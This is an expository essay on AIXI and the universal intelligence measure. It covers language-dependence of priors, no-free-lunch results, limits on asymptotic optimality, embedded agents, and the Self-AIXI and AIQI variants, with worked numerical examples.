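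| rₖ + … + rₘ | Total reward from now to the end | Deciding (the utility) |
| q | A program that might be the environment | Learning (a hypothesis) |
| U | The universal Turing machine that runs the programs | Learning |
| U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | Given all these actions, past and future, q produces exactly these observations and rewards | Learning (the update) |
| 2^(−ℓ(q)) | The weight of a program ℓ(q) bits long | Learning (the prior) |

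The equation applies Bayes' rule implicitly. Each program makes definite predictions, so one that gets any past observation or reward wrong has probability zero. The equation omits the step of rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1, which would multiply every action's total by the same number and so wouldn't change which is largest. Environments that involve chance are mixtures of deterministic ones, so the sum already includes them.

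The maxima and sums alternate because the agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next. If all the maxima came first, the equation would describe an agent that fixes all its actions in advance. A doctor who did that could not use the first patient's outcome to decide how to treat later patients.

Hutter calls universal learning and planning the agent's two key elements, and the table divides fairly cleanly between them. Learning and planning meet only where the learned weights multiply the rewards. AIXI has this split, but ideal agents in general may not, since *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a universal agent that needs no world model.

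### Why exploration needs no rule of its own

AIXI will experiment when it expects to gain more reward from what it learns than it loses by experimenting, although its equation contains no explicit rule for doing so. Suppose only two programs still fit everything it has observed. In both, each press of the left button gives a reward of 0.5. The right button gives nothing in the first program, which is 3 bits long, and a reward of 1 in the second, which is 4 bits long. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/16, so the first is twice as likely.

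If one cycle remains, AIXI presses left, because 0.5 is more than the 1/3 it can expect from pressing right. If three cycles remain, pressing left each time gives 1.5. Pressing right first has a 2/3 chance of earning nothing on that turn, after which two presses on the left give 1.0, and a 1/3 chance of leading to a total of 3.0. The average is 1.667, so AIXI presses right. The result eliminates one program, which leaves nothing to explore.

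Genewein, Franklin and colleagues explain in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be useful. Some reinforcement learning systems instead get a bonus for anything new, so they may keep seeking novelty that doesn't help them. But AIXI can also explore too little. If the program with the generous right-hand button were 6 bits long, AIXI would need more than eight remaining cycles for the experiment to be worthwhile. With eight or fewer, it would never press right or find out whether it was wrong. Robbins's rule for two coins avoids this problem with its forced tosses.

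Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't carry over to AIXI in full, because a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only what follows from the action it took. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it never tries. Hutter had already acknowledged in 2003 that no agent can have reward bounds like the error bounds for prediction. He said then that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, but he had not proved it.

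### How much of intelligence the equation contains

Hutter lists abilities that people associate with intelligence and asks how AIXI would come to have each one. Planning is built into the equation as the alternating maxima and sums, and so is memory, since AIXI keeps its whole history. Logical reasoning is not built in, but he expects AIXI to learn it if it helps to collect reward. He expects creativity for a similar reason, but says that nobody has yet formalised or proved this. He says that he has proved some of the claims on the list and that most still need work.

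So the equation defines an agent completely but does not show that the agent would have all these abilities. The argument that it would is roughly that an agent that gets as much reward as possible will have any ability that is useful for getting reward. This is plausible for abilities that do help, and AIXI has unlimited computation to find them. The argument is weaker for abilities that people value for other reasons.

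The equation is also narrower than decision theory, because it covers only agents that maximise an external reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends it to other utility functions.

### Scoring every agent

The universal intelligence measure turns the informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a number. For an agent with policy π, the score is

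Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where μ ranges over all computable environments, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is that environment's Kolmogorov complexity.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A long string of random coin tosses usually has a complexity close to its length, because no program that outputs it is much shorter than one that lists the tosses. An environment's complexity is the length of the shortest description of its rules. These lengths vary somewhat with the programming language, and no program can calculate them in general. AIXI's equation counts every program for an environment, while the measure counts only the shortest, but the two weightings are closely related. According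 to *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), they agree up to a multiplicative constant when the task is to predict a sequence.

The measure has to weight environments, because there are infinitely many of them and a plain average is impossible. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter choose weights that reward agents, on average, for preferring simple explanations, though that preference can still fail in a particular environment. They imagine a questioner who points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" has won the note and each "no" has lost it, so by the thirteenth note any sensible person says yes. The questioner then shoots anyone who does. A dim player who had missed the pattern might survive, but wouldn't be more intelligent for it. Such traps get little weight in a sum over all environments because their rules take longer to describe.

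Defining V also requires deciding how to weigh early rewards against later ones. An agent that quickly finds a way to get 0.9 per cycle has a total of about 90 after 100 cycles, while one that spends 80 cycles exploring at 0.2 and then gets 1.0 per cycle has only 36. After 1,000 cycles the explorer is ahead, by 936 to 900. The usual solution is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but someone has to choose that rate. Legg and Hutter instead include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment determines how much early rewards matter.

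### Three environments

For example, if there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. In each environment, the agent gets five presses on a panel of three buttons, and each press of the correct button gives a reward of 0.2. The correct button is A in the first environment, B in the second and C in the third.

| Agent | 1 bit (weight 0.5) | 2 bits (weight 0.25) | 3 bits (weight 0.125) | Total |
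|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist: always presses A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Generalist: tries all three, then repeats the one that paid | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |
| AIXI's policy: tries A, then B, then C, stopping at the first that pays | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.775 |
| The same, but in the order C, B, A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.625 |

The generalist scores only slightly higher than the specialist. If it scored 0.57 in each environment, it would lose, because the simplest environment has more weight than the other two combined. A specialist in the third environment would score only 0.125. The measure therefore rewards breadth less than its name suggests, unless the breadth includes the simplest environments.

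AIXI's policy beats both by using its prior and learning from each press, though the agent that starts with C does better in the third environment. An agent told which environment it was in would score 0.875, but no agent that has to find this out for itself can reach that score. The last two agents learn equally well and differ only in their expectations, which account for a difference of 0.15 in their scores here.

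Legg and Hutter argue for a ranking of some simple agents under the full measure. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment and the machine can do nothing in the others. An agent that only records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, since almost every environment has some regularity it can use. Remembering more of the past raises the score further, and so does looking ahead. Their example of why looking ahead helps is a playground slide, where resting at the bottom always gives a small reward and climbing gives none until the agent slides down, which gives a much larger one. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom except when it tries something at random. These comparisons favour the learning-plus-decision definition, because the score rises with better learning and better planning.

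Legg and Hutter are less sure how people would score. They suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. That would make it difficult to use the measure to define human-level AGI. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, treat the score as a continuum and set the level of AGI separately, at median human performance on most cognitive tasks. They say that they don't use the score literally. They also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison would set it against a language model's design and training method, or set the trained model against an AIXI that has already seen the same training data.

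### What "by construction" proves

AIXI gets the highest possible score on the measure, provided both weight environments the same way. An agent's score is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all environments, which equals its expected reward in a single environment drawn at random with those weights. Kim and Lee define AIXI as the best policy in that mixture of environments, so no other agent can score higher. *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that the measure comes from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations.

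A result like this shows that two definitions agree, but it is poor evidence that either describes intelligence. Any set of weights has its own best agent. If the three-button world gave C a weight of 1/2 and A a weight of 1/8, the agent that starts with C would score 0.775 and rank as the most intelligent by construction. If chess had all the weight, a perfect chess player that could do nothing else would rank highest. Support for the definition must therefore come from the reasons for choosing these environments and weights.

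Legg and Hutter defend the appeal to simplicity by pointing out that IQ tests already reward a preference for simple explanations. For example, the right answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) raises a separate technical objection, that some choices of prior prevent AIXI from ever coming to act optimally.

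The result shows that, once the weights are fixed, the best agent acts as if it updates on evidence and maximises expected reward. This is useful because someone could accept the informal definition without thinking that learning or expected utility had much to do with intelligence. But the result concerns only behaviour, and a giant table listing AIXI's action for every history would get the same score. Legg and Hutter accept this, saying they "simply do not care" whether a successful agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

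### Estimating the score

The measure specifies what to measure, but nobody can measure it exactly, so it is not quite an operational definition. Legg and Hutter defend this by comparing intelligence with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed set of tests, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passes them all. They argue that it is better to define the ideal and then look for good approximate tests.

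Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built such a test and called it the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. They generated environments by writing random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for random numbers. Short programs come up more often, so a plain average over the sample favours simple environments without the need to calculate K. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. They ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

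They tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In runs of 100,000 cycles, the ranking matched their expectations. The random agent came last. An agent that tracked only the average reward of each action ranked above it, followed by three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of actions directly. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, came first. It did not come first in shorter runs, apparently because its more complex world model takes longer to learn.

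Legg and Veness also varied the learning and deciding halves of MC-AIXI separately. One setting controlled how much recent history its world model could use, and the other controlled how many possible futures it simulated before each action. Simulating more futures consistently raised the score. A longer history helped up to a depth of about 8 and then seemed to stop helping, though they warn that their runs of 50,000 cycles may have been too short to show a benefit. This is modest but direct evidence that both learning and deciding contribute to the score.

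Legg and Veness's test is weaker evidence that the score measures intelligence. They judged the test partly by whether it ranked agents as they expected, and all the agents were fairly simple reinforcement learners. The general pattern held when they made several small changes to the BF set-up, but they used only one basic language. Programs of around 30 symbols often produced environments that looked incomprehensible to them. When other researchers ran a related test in small environments with random structure, people did no better than a simple form of Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect, probably rightly, that such environments suit algorithms better than people, but their own randomly generated environments may have the same problem.

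An older test, the C-test, measures only prediction, so it covers only the learning half of the learning-plus-decision definition. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced it in 1998. People or machines continue letter series such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and each item is graded by the complexity of its rule. In place of K, the test uses a quantity that also counts running time and that a computer can calculate, though slowly. For a program of 15 symbols, the calculation meant running more than 2 trillion other programs. Legg and Hutter mainly object that the test-taker never affects what comes next, and they argue that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

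Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, updates the C-test by replacing the simple Turing machine with a language model. A rule now counts as simple if the model assigns its description a high probability and can carry it out in few steps. The series "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" therefore has a short rule, "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", which would be very long for a machine with no geographical information. He gave the test to twelve language models. Their performance fell as the calculated complexity rose (a correlation of −0.79), and their overall ability correlated at 0.76 with a general index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. The method can also produce items too hard for any current model and still certify their answers.

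These results are more relevant to current AI than the BF scores are, but they come from a different prior. Legg and Hutter wanted weights that did not depend on any culture or species, whereas Hernández-Orallo deliberately uses a machine full of human knowledge.

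## Mathematical limits on measuring general intelligence

### A score that depends on the programming language

An environment's weight in the universal intelligence measure depends on the programming language used to describe it. In the three-button example, the specialist scored 0.5 and the generalist, which earned 0.6 in every environment, scored 0.525. If another language needs 3 bits instead of 2 to describe the second environment, and 4 instead of 3 for the third, the weights become 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16. The specialist still scores 0.5, but the generalist drops to 0.4125, so their ranking reverses even though neither agent's behavior has changed.

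The usual defence is the invariance theorem. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another one through an interpreter, so switching languages changes complexities by no more than the interpreter's length. In prediction, a 50-bit interpreter might lead Solomonoff induction to make about 50 extra mistakes, which hardly matters if the data go on forever. But the same 50 bits can change an environment's weight in the score by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, and no later data will correct that.

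Hibbard (2009), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the choice of programming language can give one environment almost all the weight. He constructed a language in which the program "1" runs a chosen environment, such as chess. Programs that begin with between 1 and n zeros and then a 1 do nothing, so programs for all other environments must begin with n + 1 zeros. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have a weight of less than 2^(−n). If n is 20, all other abilities combined add less than a millionth to an agent's score.

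Hibbard suggested using an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, because numbers describe so much of the physical world. This is sensible, but it makes the measure depend on our own world. He also argued, despite his reviewers' discouragement, that Occam's razor is a reason to prefer short programs as answers, while this measure uses programs as questions. Longer programs make harder questions, so arguably they should count for more.

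### Priors that the agent never corrects

A bad choice of language can also ruin AIXI's behaviour permanently. AIXI would then act like a doctor who starts out 99% sure that giving treatment B even once will doom every later patient, whatever those patients receive, and so gives everyone treatment A. However many patients A cures, their results provide no evidence about B, so the doctor remains just as sure that B is dangerous.

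Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy, some choice of the programming language used to define AIXI's prior will make AIXI follow that policy, as long as it expects enough reward from doing so. Their "dogmatic prior" puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the first deviation. If that environment has 99 times the weight of the ordinary mixture, and total reward is at most 1, deviating is worth at most 0.01, so an agent that expects 0.3 from following the policy will follow it. Bayesian updating doesn't correct the prior, because both hypotheses predict the same observations until the agent deviates.

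The chosen policy can be very poor. If it predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will too, and will do worse than someone tossing a coin. AIXI can therefore score close to the minimum when a different language sets the weights. There is also a language that gives "do nothing" a score very close to the maximum. For an agent with a fixed lifetime, Leike and Hutter constructed a language that makes every policy equally good. It scrambles the agent's actions with a secret random key that has a new bit for each cycle, so the agent's choices make no difference on average.

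Leike and Hutter call these contrived languages unnatural, but a natural one is hard to define. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank languages by how easily they simulate one another and found that the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring a short interpreter between the chosen language and a standard one would still leave somebody to choose the standard, and it wouldn't guarantee a harmless prior. For example, for a dogmatic prior with a threshold of 0.01, the bad language can run the good one with only 7 extra bits.

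The damage is limited in some cases. An agent that cares only about its next reward still learns to predict sequences, since no later punishment can deter it. Leike and Hutter also mention a class of environments in which every situation remains reachable, so no mistake is permanent. An agent in such an environment eventually acts optimally if it looks further and further ahead. Permanent failure therefore seems to require traps, or at least an agent that expects them. Adding extra exploration to AIXI also helps, but it may lead the agent into a trap if the environment contains real ones. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory of intelligence", a notable concession because Hutter invented AIXI.

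### Comparing agents without weights

Someone who doesn't want to choose weights could compare agents in each environment separately. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI meets this condition, and regarded it as necessary for optimality.

An optimal policy must be Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter showed that every policy meets this condition over all computable environments, even one that does nothing. If two policies ever act differently, a computable environment can lead them to the first situation where they do, then give either one full reward forever and the other none. Each policy therefore beats the other in some environment. Wang pointed out that an ordering of intelligence could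 be partial, with some pairs unranked. Comparing policies across all computable environments leaves every pair that ever acts differently unranked, so nobody can use this method to call one agent more intelligent than another without first deciding which environments matter.

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) compares the separation of software and hardware to Descartes's separation of mind and body. The software, f₁, produces behaviour only through an interpreter, f₂, and the environment, f₃, determines whether that behaviour succeeds. Success is therefore a property of f₃(f₂(f₁)), so a claim about f₁ alone is incomplete. This seems right, and it affects Chollet's measure too, because that measure also counts the bits in shortest programs.

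Bennett's alternative treats the mind as part of its environment and replaces simplicity with "weakness". Among the rules that fit the examples, the learner should pick the one that excludes the fewest possibilities. He proves that no other criterion learns from fewer examples if all tasks expressible in a fixed, finite vocabulary are equally likely. He defends this assumption by arguing that any other would imply that the environment favors some goals over others. But a vocabulary with more terms for one kind of task has more tasks of that kind to count, so choosing the vocabulary has much the same effect as choosing the language. Bennett's earlier paper *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reports experiments in which weakness did better than description length. These results support weakness as a rule for learning but don't make the measure more objective.

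### The no-free-lunch theorems

Giving every problem the same weight gives all agents the same average score, even though it might look like the fairest choice. David Wolpert and others proved this for several kinds of problem in the no-free-lunch theorems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a simple version. A learner sees the labels of some items and guesses the rest. If every possible assignment of labels is equally likely, all learners get the same proportion of guesses wrong on average, which is half when there are two labels.

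The doctor's problem shows why. With ten patients, there are 1,024 possible sequences of cures and failures. If treatment B cures the first nine patients, only two sequences remain, one ending in a cure and one in a failure. If all the sequences were equally likely at the start, these two still are, so the doctor has learned nothing from the nine cures about the tenth patient. Under the uniform prior over success rates that the doctor used before, a tenth cure would instead have a probability of 10/11. Averaging uniformly over problems is therefore far from neutral, because it means assuming that the past is no guide to the future. Lattimore and Hutter point out that someone who believed this would think a green sky as likely as a blue one tomorrow, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

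The theorem doesn't apply to Solomonoff's prior because the prior doesn't assign all problems equal probability. "Always blue" has a shorter program than "blue except on one particular day", which must also specify the day. Picking out one day in a thousand years usually takes about 18 bits, so a rule with a given one-day exception gets roughly 1/300,000 of the weight of the simple rule. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that a preference for simplicity is enough for learning from simple data, which casts doubt on the common claim that every field needs its own specialised algorithm.

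Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that this kind of work "simply makes an assumption for a particular prior". Lattimore and Hutter do assume a prior, but they argue for it openly. Wolpert doesn't recommend the uniform average either. He uses it to show that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it faces. Saying that real problems are not uniformly distributed does not settle which algorithm to use.

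One of Wolpert's examples suggests that the assumption is fairly easy to accept. Scientists often choose between methods by checking which one best predicts held-back data. A scientist who always chose the method that predicted those data worst would do just as well, averaged uniformly over all problems. Hardly anyone would copy that procedure, so nearly everyone already rejects the uniform average, though Wolpert adds that nobody has written down exactly what they assume instead. Doubts about Occam's razor are a separate matter.

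Optimisation aims to find the option with the highest value. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* describes exactly when all algorithms perform equally well on a plain average over a set of problems. The condition is that shuffling the values among the options of any problem in the set always produces another problem in the set. Very few sets have this property, and practical ones probably don't. For example, shuffling the heights on a map of real hills produces jagged terrain unlike any a surveyor would have to search.

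Avoiding the theorem doesn't guarantee much success, though. Lattimore and Hutter call their first positive result "extremely weak" because it shows only that some algorithm does better than guessing, perhaps by very little. Doing much better requires suitable training data. In their example, the correct label for each of the 16 four-bit strings is its first bit. A learner that sees only the eight strings starting with 0 will probably conclude that every label is 0 and mislabel the other eight. A random selection of examples would very likely reveal the rule.

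Hibbard extended the no-free-lunch result to agents. He considered finite environments that never return to an earlier state, and gave equal weight to all those with the same number of states. Every agent then has the same measured intelligence, equal to the average of the possible rewards. He thought the physical universe was an environment of this kind, and concluded that a useful measure has to favour environments in which the past helps to predict the future.

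### What no agent can compute or learn

Even if everyone agreed on a language, the score would still not be computable and AIXI would be impossible to build. Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Distant rewards add little to the total, so an agent could follow a table of AIXI's choices for the first k cycles and then do anything. However, building this agent would require knowing AIXI's choices for those cycles.

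A different standard requires only that an agent eventually act as well as possible in every computable environment, however it performs in the early cycles. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) call such an agent strongly asymptotically optimal. They proved that no deterministic policy (one that never chooses at random) meets this standard if it discounts future rewards in any computable way.

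The proof starts with an environment that has two buttons, where "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives nothing. An agent that comes to act optimally here must at some point stop making long runs of presses on "down". Now consider a second environment that is identical up to that point, but in which a long enough run of "down" afterwards unlocks a reward of 1 for every further press. The run is worth making because it uses up only a quarter of the value of the agent's future. But the agent never makes it, so it sees the same rewards in both environments and stays at least 1/4 short of the optimal value forever. An agent therefore fails in the second environment if it stops exploring, and in the first if it doesn't.

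A weaker standard requires the agent to act optimally only on average over time, so it can keep exploring as long as it does so less and less often. No computable deterministic policy meets this standard either, because an environment can be programmed to compute the agent's next action and give a reward of 1 for any other action, leaving the agent with no reward at all. With the usual fixed-rate discounting, Lattimore and Hutter found an uncomputable agent that succeeds. It acts on the first hypothesis in its list that fits everything so far, but switches at random to periods of exploration that gradually become longer and rarer. Laurent Orseau had proved in 2010 that AIXI fails even the weaker standard, because in some environments it stops exploring permanently.

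Lattimore and Hutter did not think this result ruled out AGI. The environment that defeats a computable agent has to contain a copy of the agent, so it is about as complex as the agent, and such environments are rare in nature. Their complexity would give them a very low weight in the universal intelligence measure. An agent that chooses at random is also harder to predict. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restricts the impossibility result to deterministic policies and reports that several agents achieve asymptotic optimality.

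The standard is also strange. An agent that walks into an inescapable trap counts as optimal from then on, because nothing it could do there would be better. Leike and Hutter add that an agent built to meet the weaker standard must sometimes explore even when it knows this is probably dangerous. Failing a test that rewards such behavior doesn't count much against an agent. Orseau's result is more worrying, because AIXI learns and chooses exactly as the definition requires and still stops exploring too early.

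### Agents that meet their equals

AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable. If two AIXI agents play a game against each other, each is part of the other's environment, so neither agent's hypotheses include its true environment. Solomonoff's guarantee therefore does not apply, because it requires the true environment to be among the hypotheses. Game theorists call this requirement a "grain of truth". A smaller agent can have a similar problem if it has to predict an equally complex rival that is also predicting it.

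AIXI also treats itself as separate from its world. It predicts what it will observe after each action but doesn't predict its own actions, so it cannot use information about itself to predict others. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Hutter and other colleagues (2025), describes agents that consider whole universes, including themselves, and predict their own actions along with their observations.

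Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to put the true universe back on the list of hypotheses. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, even when those programs consult the oracle themselves. It avoids contradiction by answering at random in certain borderline cases. The list can then include universes that contain other agents of the same kind, and the agents' predictions of one another become consistent. No computer could run such an agent, but the extension shows that the gap in AIXI's hypotheses can be closed without contradiction.

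The repair also affects the decision theory half of the definition. Suppose two identical agents can each cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets nothing. An agent that treats its opponent's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting scores higher whatever the opponent does. An embedded agent takes its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. Both agents maximise expected utility, but only the embedded agent conditions its prediction of the other's choice on its own. The definition therefore leaves open which decision theory an agent should use against a copy of itself.

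### Whether AGI is relative to a set of tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, the probability of each task, a measure of performance and a resource budget. A system must also satisfy nine axioms, including breadth, transfer of skills between tasks, robustness and good calibration. Majumdar concludes that any claim about AGI that omits the distribution of tasks is undefined, that tiny changes in the distribution can stop a system from counting as AGI, and that no computer program can certify that a system is AGI.

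The claim about relativity is correct, but the proof is weak. It compares two distributions that each contain a single task, one that the system does well and one that it does badly, so naturally the verdicts differ. But Majumdar intends his breadth axiom to exclude systems that are good at only one thing, and neither distribution has any breadth. The proof doesn't show whether two reasonable, broad sets of tasks would give different verdicts on the same system, which is what people arguing about AGI would want to know.

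"Arbitrarily small" changes do not generally destroy the property either, because the axioms allow some failures and Majumdar's own theorem assumes a change larger than the permitted failure rate. A system that may fail 5% of tasks and currently fails 1% would still pass until tasks that it always fails had replaced about 4% of the distribution. Only a system already at the limit is as fragile as he suggests. His robustness theorem has a similar gap. It treats any chance of a drop in performance as a violation, but the axiom permits drops on a stated share of tasks, so the proof works only if that share is zero.

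The result about certification relies on Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can examine every other program and decide whether its behaviour has some given property. The difficulty arises because a program can run forever, so a tester can't always wait to see what it does. Majumdar's agents have limited computing time, so a tester can run them on every task if the list is finite. If the list is endless, a random sample of 10,000 tasks would usually estimate a failure rate near 5% to within half a percentage point. Sampling doesn't give the certainty Majumdar asks for, but neither does any examination of people. An agent may lack the resources to test itself this thoroughly, but that practical limit doesn't follow from Rice's theorem.

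### If everyone agreed on the weights

If everyone agreed on a language, a set of tasks and a budget, any two observers would rank the same agents in the same order. Hibbard's language that favours chess and Majumdar's shifting distributions would not undermine that ranking, and the uniform average behind the no-free-lunch theorems would matter only if people had chosen it. These results therefore count only against a ranking that is independent of the observer. A ranking that depends on agreed choices can still be informative, much as a school exam mark can be although it is relative to a syllabus.

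Agreement would not help an agent that stops exploring too soon. Such an agent can revise its beliefs correctly and maximise expected reward at every step, yet keep choosing a worse action indefinitely. This counts against the learning-plus-decision definition, at least for people who think the two parts are sufficient, because the agent does both perfectly. A defender could reply that the agent had an unlucky prior, but then a good prior is a third requirement, which the definition doesn't include.

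AIXI would also still be missing from its own hypotheses. This is a worse problem for AIXI as a specification of ideal behaviour than for the measure, which can still score an agent in every computable environment. Uncomputability is a less serious problem because estimates are still possible.

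## Theorems on whether learning and deciding are separate parts

AIXI learns by weighing programs and decides by searching through possible futures, so its two parts are easy to tell apart. A structural reading of the learning-plus-decision definition requires the same division in every intelligent system, with one part that predicts and another that chooses. A functional reading requires only that the system behave as a good learner and decision maker would, whatever is inside it.

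Theorists have described one ideal agent that does almost no planning and another that has no world model, meaning no learned predictor of what each action will lead to. Others have proved that any agent that succeeds at enough different goals must contain a world model. These results rely on different definitions of having a model, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

### An agent that predicts itself

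AIXI wastes computation because after every observation it searches all possible futures again and keeps nothing from the previous search. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes Self-AIXI, which replaces most of this search with predictions of its own behaviour. Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's weighted mixture of possible environments and adds a weighted mixture of policies, which are hypotheses about how it will act. It updates both by Bayes' rule.

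For each available action, Self-AIXI estimates the reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as its self-model predicts, and it chooses the action with the highest estimate. AIXI's equation has a maximum for every future cycle, but Self-AIXI maximises only over the current action and averages over the later actions its self-model predicts.

Legg and Hutter's playground slide shows how this can work. Suppose each visit lasts two turns and starts at the bottom, where resting gives a reward of 1 per turn and climbing gives nothing. At the top, the agent can slide down for a reward of 5 or stay there for nothing. At first, the self-model gives each action a probability of 1/2. Resting is then worth 1 now plus an expected 0.5 on the next turn, for a total of 1.5. Climbing is worth nothing now plus an expected 2.5 on the next turn. Self-AIXI therefore climbs, then slides down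 for the reward of 5.

After the agent has seen itself slide once, the predicted chance of sliding rises to 2/3 and the value of climbing to 3.33, if its self-model follows the doctor's formula, (s + 1)/(n + 2). After ten slides, climbing is worth 4.58, close to the 5 that AIXI would have found by searching ahead. Each choice improves slightly on the behaviour that the self-model predicted, and the self-model then updates to predict the improved behaviour.

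Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's under certain assumptions. One is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. Another is that its shortfall from the best possible reward is not much larger after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. They conjectured that this second assumption holds except in exotic cases. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* later showed that it can fail. The paper gives a computable environment and a choice of programming language for which Self-AIXI never converges to AIXI.

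A similar failure can happen on the slide. If the self-model initially gives sliding only a 10% chance, climbing is worth 0.5, so the agent rests on every visit. It never sees what it would do at the top, so its self-model stays wrong even though it understands the slide perfectly. AIXI avoids this mistake because it works out its best later action instead of predicting one. Kim and Lee fix the problem by making Self-AIXI occasionally act at random, so that it sometimes reaches the top, slides, and corrects its self-model.

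In small experiments by Catt and colleagues, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that Self-AIXI arguably also describes human planning, since people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

### An agent without a world model

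Self-AIXI still learns a model of its environment. Kim and Lee removed that as well, in an agent they call AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction). AIQI predicts only its own return, which is its total reward over the next H steps, with later rewards counting for less. Kim and Lee scale the return to lie between 0 and 1 and round it down to one of M levels. At each step, AIQI does the following:

1. For each available action, it predicts the probability of every possible return, given the whole history and that action.
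2. It works out each action's expected return.
3. It usually takes the action with the highest expected return, but with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.
4. It adds the action and what followed to its history.

The learning is Bayesian, as in AIXI, but the hypotheses are rules for predicting returns instead of descriptions of environments. For each patient who got treatment B, a doctor who worked this way with H set to five would count the cures among that patient and the next four. The doctor would have no separate estimate of B's success rate and would never think through a course of treatment.

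An action's return becomes available to AIQI only H steps later, so Kim and Lee use N predictors that take turns. If H is 5 and N is 8, the predictor used at step 100 learns from the returns for steps 92, 84, 76 and so on. The return for step 92 covers rewards up to step 96, so it is available by step 100.

Kim and Lee proved that, for any tolerance ε above zero, suitable settings will eventually keep AIQI's expected return within ε of the best possible, with probability 1. For example, if ε is 0.1 and each reward counts for 90% as much as one a step earlier, AIQI can meet this guarantee by acting at random once in 1,000 steps, using 1,000 levels of return, looking 66 steps ahead and rotating 104 predictors. AIXI can't give this guarantee, because Lattimore and Hutter proved it impossible for every agent that never chooses at random. The modified Self-AIXI has a similar guarantee, so AIQI's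 advantage here comes from its exploration, not from its lack of a world model.

The guarantee depends on a grain of truth among AIQI's hypotheses. This is harder to arrange than it is for a weather predictor, because AIQI's return depends on its later actions, which depend on its predictions. One of its hypotheses must therefore correctly predict the returns of an agent that uses those hypotheses. Kim and Lee meet this requirement with the same reflective oracles that let embedded agents predict one another, so no computer could run the agent in the theorem.

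AIQI can also go wrong when it learns from someone else's history. Suppose the records come from a child who climbs the slide but goes down it only one time in ten. AIXI would learn from them what sliding does, so it would climb and slide. AIQI would rest, because it would learn the child's average return for climbing, which is only 0.5 because the child wasted most of the climbs. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail this way even when the history contains enough information for another agent to act optimally.

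### Facts and values in one number

| Agent | What it learns to predict | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | The environment | Searches all future courses of action |
| Self-AIXI | The environment and its own behaviour | Compares only the current actions |
| AIQI | Its own return | Compares predicted returns, with some random actions |

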